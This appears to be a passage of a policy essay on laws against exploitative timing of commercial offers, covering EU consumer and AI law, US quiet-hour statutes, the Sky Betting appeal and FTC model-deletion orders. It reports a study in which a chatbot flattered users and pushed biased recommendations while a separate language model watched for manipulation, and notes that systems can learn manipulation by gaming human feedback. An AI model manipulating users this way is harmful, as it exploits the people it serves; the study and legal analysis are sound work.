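EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. A similar right covers most consumer loans. But the customer has to act to undo the purchase, which an exhausted person may not do. A confirmation rule instead cancels the order if the customer does nothing. The withdrawal right for online purchases doesn't cover gambling. A delay before each bet would defeat the purpose of many bets, so a delay before a deposit reaches the account would be more practical.

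### Warnings during a conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a program that monitors a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation. An animated dog beside the chat barks when a separate language model detects one of five patterns: flattery, brand bias, claims to human experience, topics slipped in that the user didn't ask about, or harmful advice.

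In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used each pattern once per task. For example, it warmly praised one hotel although a nearby one was cheaper and better rated. One group had no watchdog. Two groups read a briefing on manipulation beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two received warnings during the chat, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing.

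People without the watchdog followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Those shown warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%, the only statistically significant reduction. Those required to write an answer followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure, although this requirement was expected to work best. The briefings had no significant effect.

Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings did not make people noticeably better at spotting them. The barking may simply have made people more cautious, which could also lead them to reject good advice. The groups were small, and the participants were not chosen for being tired or upset. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite evidence that people disregard warnings that interrupt a task and get used to ones they see repeatedly.

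A watchdog program that checks only the text can't detect exploitative timing. A polite and accurate loan offer contains no flattery or pressure, even if the chatbot waited until 1 a.m. to make it. The program would also need data on the time and the person's state. People might reasonably prefer to trust an independent program on their own device with that information, rather than the company selling the loan.

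### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a passing circumstance such as temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as such a situation, but states that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, do not.

On that reading, this ban excludes ordinary fatigue and most distress, but it may cover a lender that times offers for people already deep in debt.

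Tired or lonely people have to rely on a separate ban on manipulation, which covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies to a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company can violate it without intending to distort anyone's decisions. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, which is how exploitative timing could arise.

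Both bans require actual or likely significant harm. Gambling losses could meet that test, especially if they build up over months, but buying an unwanted pair of $80 headphones almost certainly wouldn't. It is also unclear whether choosing when to send an accurate message counts as a manipulative technique.

The bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so they can stop a company from using a trained model as well as from sending particular messages. They do not require the company to discard the log, so it could train a replacement model on the same sales.

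### EU consumer law

The current Unfair Commercial Practices Directive describes something closer to exploitative timing. Under it, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader who detects a teenager's vulnerable mood and targets them with emotional ads at a specific time. This closely resembles what Wynn-Williams alleges about Facebook.

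But the trader must be aware of the circumstance. A company whose model shows that slow typists buy more at midnight may know nothing about their moods.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The act would add any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to the current definition of vulnerable consumers, which refers to infirmity, age or credulity.

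Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Act's recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. They add that the Act would treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This matters for notifications, which often lead people to watch videos for an hour without buying anything.

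*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that exhaustion, distress, loneliness and money trouble can all change how people respond to commercial pressure. The proposed wording would probably cover a recent bereavement, but ordinary tiredness at night is unlikely to be grave enough to qualify.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would also require companies to provide an off switch for features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or that the companies could reasonably foresee would encourage it. The foresight test is useful because it could cover a timing pattern that a model learned without instructions. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, streaks and misleading push notifications among these features, so a notification sent at midnight about a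 genuine discount might not count.

The Commission considered switching such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about business models and consumer experience. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said many adults like them, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. But people could still turn on streaks that were off by default. An off switch hidden in a menu would probably help few people, since most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues limited their use only once they had a convenient tool and some guidance.

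ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that books and television can be engrossing too. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a weaker argument against the off switch, since people can want to limit their use without having a disorder.

The proposal left out a more relevant provision, a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favored. The proposed article bans ads based on profiling only when they target minors or use sensitive data, such as health data. An inference that someone is depressed could count as health data, but the hour of the day doesn't. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that companies wouldn't have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy but also lets companies remain unaware of users'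 vulnerabilities.

A related proposal, the KIDS Act, would ban addictive features for children. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two texts are the first to use "addictive design" in operative EU provisions. The rules described here regulate practices and interfaces, so a company could stop sending its midnight countdowns and still train on data from the sales they produced.

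### Night-time notifications to minors

Two American states have passed laws that set quiet hours for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, bars platforms with addictive feeds from sending minors notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent. The law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalizes the rules. She published a draft of them in September 2025.

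In 2024, California passed a similar law that also covers school hours. A federal judge blocked its notification limits that December, partly because other companies could still send minors the same kinds of alerts. For example, a sports site could announce a result at 1 a.m., while Facebook could not.

Compliance with these laws is easy to check because an inspector needs only the recipient's age and the time of the message. But like any quiet hours, they allow a platform to send its most effective message at 11:55 p.m. and to use a model trained on adults' late-night clicks. They also don't apply to a shop or a betting site that has no addictive feed.

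### The Sky Betting judgment

An English case tested whether a vulnerable person's consent to marketing is valid. A man with a gambling problem sued Sky Betting and Gaming, saying that its use of cookies, his personal data and targeted marketing between 2017 and 2019 had made him gamble and lose more. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favor. He had taken steps that indicated consent, but the judge found that his gambling problem had left him unable to consent freely enough.

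The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on April 21, 2026. According to its official summary, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test for consent is objective. A company has to show that the person clearly signaled agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what was in the person's mind, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant. The company and the data protection regulator both argued that a company's knowledge of a gambling problem should matter, but the court rejected this.

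Under an objective test, consent is a weak protection against exploitative timing. Someone who agrees to a casino's messages after a bad night has probably given valid consent, even if they would have refused the next morning. The test has a practical advantage, though, because companies can't directly observe a person's mental state, and a stricter test might push them to collect more data about it.

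The Court of Appeal decided that the case must return to the High Court, and it held only that profiling the man for marketing was not *necessarily* unlawful. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks side remarks in the judgment may open another line of argument. IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* points to warnings about whether it is fair to process vulnerable people's data at all.

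A claim based on fairness could cover more than one about messages, because data protection law applies to any processing of personal data, including training a model on it. The EU's board of national data protection authorities said in 2024 that regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. That opinion doesn't bind British courts, and a claimant would still have to show that using these records was unfair.

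### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission has used the most direct remedy against trained models. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and several of its orders have required companies to delete models as well as data, so that they don't keep the benefit of records they shouldn't have had:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had taken deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it.
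- In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after misleading people about the feature.
- In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

Most such orders come from settlements, so courts have rarely tested the remedy. In these cases, the company had obtained or handled the data improperly. A similar order would fit a company that promised to use sleep data only for a health feature and then trained a sales model on it.

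An ordinary purchase log is harder to challenge, because the shop needs to record its sales. The FTC would have to argue that the midnight offers were themselves unfair, and that the shop therefore obtained the resulting records improperly. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. But the company would reply that customers could have ignored the message or turned notifications off, and most deployed systems offer that option.

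Even a successful deletion order might leave some of the contamination in place, because the deleted policy has already influenced which messages people received, and the newer logs include their responses. Everalbum's order covered models developed even partly with the disputed data, but it is unclear whether such wording would also cover a model trained on behavior that the deleted model had produced.
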